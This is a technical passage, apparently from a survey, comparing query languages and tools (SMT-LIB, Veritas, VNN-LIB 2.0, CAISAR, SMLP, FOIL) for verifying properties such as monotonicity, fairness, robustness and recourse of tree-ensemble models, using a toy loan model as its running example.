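In the YouTube query described earlier, which looks for a single word that changes the predicted views a hundredfold, extra variables let the solver choose both the word and the rest of the title. Without them, the user would have to run a separate query for each word. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the view count, so a hundredfold change is a difference of 2 in the score.

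Devos and colleagues limited the answers to fewer than 12 words and sometimes required particular words. The solver found a list of title words that included "news", "breaking" and "channel", for which adding "no" raised the prediction from 100,000 views to 100 million. In another answer, adding "Christmas" lowered it from a million views to 1,000. The model's average error on test data was 0.38, or a factor of about 2.4, so these thousandfold changes are far larger than its usual error.

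The language also lets users define a small change in unusual ways. For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, Devos and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by less than 75 brightness levels out of 255, and the total change over all pixels had to be less than 3,000. They also required the model to give the new digit a probability of at least 99 per cent and the original digit at most 1 per cent. Answering each question took 10 to 45 seconds.

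### Veritas: the largest difference between two scores

Veritas, the best-first search tool, accepts a narrower kind of query. Devos and colleagues write it as an optimization problem:

maximize T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁) over all x₁, x₂ in X that satisfy C(x₁, x₂)

T₁ and T₂ are ensembles, which may be the same, and C is a condition on the inputs. If T₁ always returns zero, this becomes an ordinary range query. The four properties of the loan model take the following form:

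| Property | Maximize | Condition | Maximum | The property holds if the maximum is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score limit b | f(x) | none | 2.5 | at most b |
| Monotonicity in income | f(x) − f(x′) | income ≤ income′, g = g′ | 0 | at most 0 |
| Similar scores for both groups | f(x) − f(x′) | income = income′ | 3 | at most c |
| Similar scores for similar incomes | f(x) − f(x′) | incomes at most 0.5 apart, g = g′ | 3.5 | at most c |

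The result is a number rather than a yes or no, so we can also use it to compare features. Devos and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that wants to know which attribute most affects the health scores of middle-aged women. The company would run one query per attribute and compare the maxima. In the loan model, changing only the income can move the score by up to 3.5, compared with up to 3 for changing only the group.

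A lender can check the effects of an update by comparing the old and new ensembles. Suppose the lender raises the leaf value −2.5 in tree 2 to −1, so that people in group 1 with an income of at least 40 get the loan. If both ensembles receive the same input (x₁ = x₂), the largest value of new score minus old score is 1.5. The largest value of old minus new is 0, which proves that nobody's score has fallen.

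Devos and colleagues used Veritas to search for words that, when added to a few fixed words in a YouTube title, would increase the predicted views the most. For "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. The SMT query only requires a change by a factor of 100, so the solver can stop at the first example. Veritas keeps improving its best answer until it reaches the time limit, which was 30 seconds in this test.

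However, the third and fourth rows of the table limit the difference between the scores, not the labels. As the comparison with SensPB showed, the two inputs with the largest score gap may get the same label. In theory, the condition C could require f(x₁) < 0 and f(x₂) ≥ 0, since it can be any function of the inputs. But Veritas must be able to reject an unfinished list of leaves when no permitted input can complete it, and with a condition on the score, this check would itself be a range query.

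A single difference between two class scores also can't fully describe the predictions of a model with several classes. If class b can score higher than class a, the model may still predict a third class that scores higher than both.

This limit matters when a tree ensemble chooses actions, as in a planning problem. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* describes a method that groups the possible states and repeatedly checks whether the ensemble would choose a given action in at least one state of a group. Each check must compare that action with all the others, not just one. The paper calls Veritas's query language limited and encodes richer constraints as extra trees and decision variables.

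An extra tree can enforce a rule by penalizing inputs that break it. Suppose the loan model also recorded housing, and no tenant could have an income below 20. We could add a tree to T₂ that returns −1,000 for tenants with lower incomes and 0 for everyone else. At the maximum, x₂ would then never be one of those tenants. Veritas subtracts the score of x₁, so a tree added to T₁ would have to return +1,000 for them instead.

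### Searching a list of output configurations

Both forms start a new search for every question. *OC-space* instead searches the set of all output configurations. According to its abstract, many existing verification tasks take time linear or quadratic in the size of this set.

The reason is easy to see if the verifier already has a list of all the boxes and their scores. A range query compares each score with the limit, so its time is linear in the length of the list. For a two-input property, the verifier checks pairs of boxes B and B′:

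| Property | Boxes B and B′ violate it if |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature j | they overlap on all other features, B has the higher score, and some value of feature j in B is no larger than some value in B′ |
| Independence from features S | they overlap on all features outside S and have different labels |
| Global robustness | they are close enough on every feature for some x in B and x′ in B′ to be within ε, and they have different labels |

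In the loan model, this means comparing two boxes with incomes below 40 and two with incomes of 40 or more. The two high-income boxes overlap on income but have different labels, so the model violates independence from the group.

Checking every pair takes quadratic time. The eight-tree housing model has 148 billion ordered pairs, which would take about 25 minutes to check at 100 million pairs per second. *OC-space* therefore uses spatial indexes, which are data structures for finding objects by location. One common kind encloses nearby boxes in a larger box, then encloses several of these in a still larger one. If a large box doesn't overlap the region of interest, the search can skip everything inside it. In the loan model, an index on income would avoid comparing any low-income box with a high-income one.

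Once the list exists, the lender can use it to answer any number of questions, including some that the other two forms do not cover. For example, adding up the volumes of all boxes that score at least zero gives the approved share of the domain.

The approach depends on the verifier being able to list all the configurations. *OC-space* describes this as often feasible, but VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, could not finish with five deep trees trained on digit images. If the count for the housing models merely doubled with each tree after the eighth, a 50-tree model would have about 1.7 × 10^18 configurations, too many to list. Growth may slow in models with few features, because there can't be more output configurations than grid cells.

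### VNN-LIB and two copies of a model

Researchers who verify neural networks already share a query format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query refers to a model stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. The verifier can therefore check the same file that the lender uses to make decisions.

The first version of VNN-LIB could not express two-input properties directly because VNN-LIB and ONNX could refer to only one network at a time, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that the verified file then differs from the one in use. Merging also prevents the verifier from reusing what it has derived about one copy when analysing the other.

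Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, removes this restriction. A query can declare several networks and mark one as equal to another. Monotonicity and global robustness are the examples that Roy and colleagues give for this feature. For the loan model, the monotonicity query would look like this, apart from the version number and the limits on the inputs:

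```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (== X[1] X2[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

Position 0 holds the income and position 1 the group. As in SMT-LIB, a solution would be a counterexample.

The new version also requires every query to specify its number type. With "float32", the verifier must account for the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. With "real", the user allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the actual program. The same distinction matters for XGBoost models, which also use 32-bit numbers.

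VNN-LIB 2.0 can therefore express all four base properties, but a verifier that reads it may not be able to check them for trees. The definition doesn't restrict the format to neural networks, and ONNX has operators for tree ensembles, but most verifiers that read VNN-LIB were written for neural networks and support only some ONNX operators. Verifiers also don't have to support queries with several networks, and can report that they accept only one.

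### CAISAR: one specification for several verifiers

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that translates a single specification for nine verifiers. Users write the specification in WhyML, a language from software verification that has the quantifiers "forall" and "exists". The expression m @@ x stands for the output of model m on input x. Monotonicity in income can then be written in a form close to its mathematical definition: for all x and x′ that satisfy the conditions on income and group, f @@ x ≤ f @@ x′.

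Many of the verifiers accept only one network with simple limits on its inputs and outputs. CAISAR therefore moves part of the specification into the network. To compare f(x) with f(x′), it can build a larger network that takes both inputs, contains f twice and returns the difference. The verifier then checks whether this output is always at least zero.

This is possible because CAISAR represents neural networks and support vector machines, another type of classifier, in the same internal format. It also accepts XGBoost models but processes them separately. Alberti and colleagues tested no tree models, so their experiments do not show how well two-input properties work for tree models.

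OCaml's *package caisar*, the documentation for version 5.0, describes how CAISAR represents an XGBoost model. CAISAR adds the base score to the sum of the trees, then either applies a sigmoid or leaves the result unchanged. This avoids the error Kumar warns about, omitting the base score. Each split also has a setting for missing values, but its only option sends them to the left child. XGBoost can learn to send them either way, so a lender with missing data should check that the translated model gives the same scores as the original.

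### What an existential query cannot express

In all the examples above, the verifier checks only whether there exist one or two inputs that satisfy some constraints. Such existential queries are enough to check any property that a fixed number of inputs can violate, but not the requirement that every rejected applicant has some change that would lead to approval.

Suppose applicants to the lender can change their income but not their group. We could try a query with two copies of the model:

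f(income, g) < 0 and f(income′, g) ≥ 0

This has a solution, since an applicant in group 0 could raise their income from 30 to 50. But the solution shows only that one rejected applicant can get approved, and having no solution would mean that none can. We can't tell from either result whether all of them can. A counterexample is an applicant whom the model rejects at every possible income, like everyone in group 1.

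Adding more copies does not help. Suppose some query with k copies had a solution exactly when a model breaks the requirement. A model that rejects everyone breaks it, so the query has a solution, consisting of k inputs and their scores. Now change the model to approve everyone in a narrow range of incomes that contains none of these k inputs. The k scores stay the same, so the query still has this solution. But every applicant can now get the loan by moving into that range, so the model meets the requirement and the query should have no solution.

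This argument assumes that we write the query without knowing the trees. If we know their thresholds, we can use one copy for each income segment. The loan model has two segments, so the query is:

f(20, g) < 0 and f(60, g) < 0

Its solution is g = 1, which correctly shows that people in group 1 have no way to get approved. But the number of copies grows quickly. If applicants could change three features with 50 thresholds each, the formula would need 51³ = 132,651 copies of the ensemble.

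A quantifier expresses the same condition with a single copy. Full SMT-LIB has quantifiers, so we can state that the score is negative at every permitted income:

```
(assert (forall ((i2 Real))
  (=> (and (<= 0.0 i2) (<= i2 100.0))
      (< (f i2 g) 0.0))))
```

The arrow "=>" means "implies". The solver has to find a group g for which this is true, and again the answer is 1. Such questions belong to a complexity class one level above NP, so they are usually much harder to solve. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers. CAISAR's language has them, but the platform doesn't directly support formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", because it has to translate them into quantifier-free queries.

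We can also answer the question from a list of output configurations. We take the boxes of all approved applicants and ignore the features that applicants can change. Every applicant can get approved exactly when the resulting boxes together cover all permitted values of the features that applicants cannot change. In the loan model, the only approved box covers group 0 with incomes from 40 upwards. Once we ignore income, it covers group 0 but not group 1, so the requirement fails. However, checking whether many boxes cover the domain can take much longer than comparing pairs.

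### SMLP and FOIL: languages with both quantifiers

A few tools and logics are designed to combine existential and universal quantifiers. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, which translates tree models, polynomials and neural networks into formulas for SMT solvers. The prover is typically used in engineering to find system settings that satisfy a requirement for all inputs, even if the settings deviate slightly.

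The search for an applicant without a way to approval has the same structure. The features that applicants can't change replace the settings, those they can change replace the inputs, and the requirement is a negative score. For the loan model, the tool would look for a group that the lender rejects at every income, and it should return group 1. If it found no such group, that would prove that everyone has a way to approval.

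FOIL is a logic for questions about classifiers with yes/no features, which Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*. Its variables stand for descriptions of inputs, which may leave some features open. A query can use two basic statements as well as the usual logical connectives and quantifiers:

- Pos(x) means that x is a complete description and the model gives it the positive label.
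- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with everything in x and may fill in further features.

To apply FOIL to the loan model, we replace income with the yes/no feature "income of at least 40". The requirement that everyone has a way to approval becomes:

for all u: Fixed(u) → there is a y with u ⊆ y and Pos(y)

Fixed(u) means that u specifies the features applicants can't change and no others. We can define it in FOIL by giving one example of such a description. The loan model fails for the description "group 1, income open", because neither completion leads to approval.

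FOIL refers only to labels, so it can't express a limit on the score. It can't express numerical distances either, although it can express that two inputs differ in at most a fixed number of features.

Arenas and colleagues found that evaluating FOIL queries can be hard even for models considered easy to interpret, such as single decision trees. Restricting either the models or the queries makes evaluation tractable. For ensembles, even the shortest interesting query, ∃x Pos(x), is NP-hard, because evaluating it means deciding whether the model approves anyone.

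Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2024) show in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* that FOIL can't express some important questions about explanations, and that its generality means it takes a lot of computation to evaluate on decision trees. They propose two logics for single trees whose queries need only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over yes/no variables can be true. These guarantees do not extend to ensembles.

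### Which form expresses which property

The table compares the forms. A "yes" means a user can write the property in that form, not that a verifier can check it for a large tree ensemble.

| Form | Score limit | Monotone score | Same label for all groups | Same label for similar inputs | Every rejected applicant has a way to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB without quantifiers | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with many copies |
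| SMT-LIB with quantifiers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Veritas | yes | yes | only score gaps | only score gaps | no |
| List of output configurations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | yes | only by merging copies | only by merging copies | only by merging copies | only by merging many copies |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with many copies |
| CAISAR | yes | yes | yes | yes | not directly |
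| FOIL | no | only for labels | yes | by number of changed features | yes |

None of the logical forms directly expresses the share of inputs that violate a property. A solver can find violations one after another, but measuring how common they are requires a counting method such as BoxQTE or XCount, or a complete list of output configurations.

### What generality costs

A general-purpose method can be fast. Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging, the method that Chen and colleagues designed for robustness, on handwritten digits. Each of the 12,600 calculations produced an upper bound on how far a wrong digit's score could exceed the right digit's. Veritas reached merging's best bound faster than merging did in 98 per cent of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59 per cent.

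Devos and colleagues also compared their SMT method with merging on 2,250 questions about digits, with a simple limit on each pixel. Merging failed to prove robustness in 5.7 per cent of cases where the SMT method succeeded. When they added the confidence requirements and the limit on total change, the SMT method gave a more precise answer in 36.3 per cent of cases. Merging ignored these extra conditions, so the second result reflects a more expressive language rather than a better search.

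The specialized tool SensPB, however, was far faster than both Veritas and a plain SMT encoding on most of the models tested, though Veritas was solving a harder problem. A lender who always checks the same property will probably benefit from such a tool.

Translating a model for a more general verifier can make verification much slower. In an experiment with CAISAR, Alberti and colleagues checked the robustness of a support vector machine on ten digits. SAVer, which was built only for this task, took 35 to 53 milliseconds per digit. PyRAT, a neural-network verifier that received the translated model from CAISAR, took 18.6 to 22 seconds per digit, about 350 to 550 times as long. Both tools gave the same answers.

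Another test used neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. PyRAT settled six of ten properties of the original networks within the time limit, but only two when CAISAR added the scaling of inputs and outputs to the networks. Alberti and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to CAISAR splitting the inputs into single numbers, since neural-network verifiers work best on large arrays.

They also tried to verify a global property of two networks, that their outputs differ by at most 0.125 for every input with five values between 0 and 1. The property takes only nine lines to write, but every verifier they tried ran out of time.

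*OC-space* reports that its general approach can be faster than tools built for a single task. This is plausible for models with few enough output configurations to list, because the approach can reuse the list and use an index to quickly narrow down the pairs to check. It is less likely for large ensembles with many features, where a search such as Veritas can sometimes prove a bound after building only a small fraction of the configurations.

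Translation can also introduce errors. On the networks with added scaling, one version of the verifier Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should hold. CAISAR revealed the problem by sending the same query to other verifiers, which gave different results. Running the model on a reported counterexample also exposes this kind of error.

A false proof is harder to detect because it comes with no input to test. Roy and colleagues have therefore formalized the meaning of VNN-LIB queries in the proof assistant Agda, so that developers can prove their translations correct. They have also received proposals for a standard format for proof certificates, which would let a separate program check a verifier's proofs.
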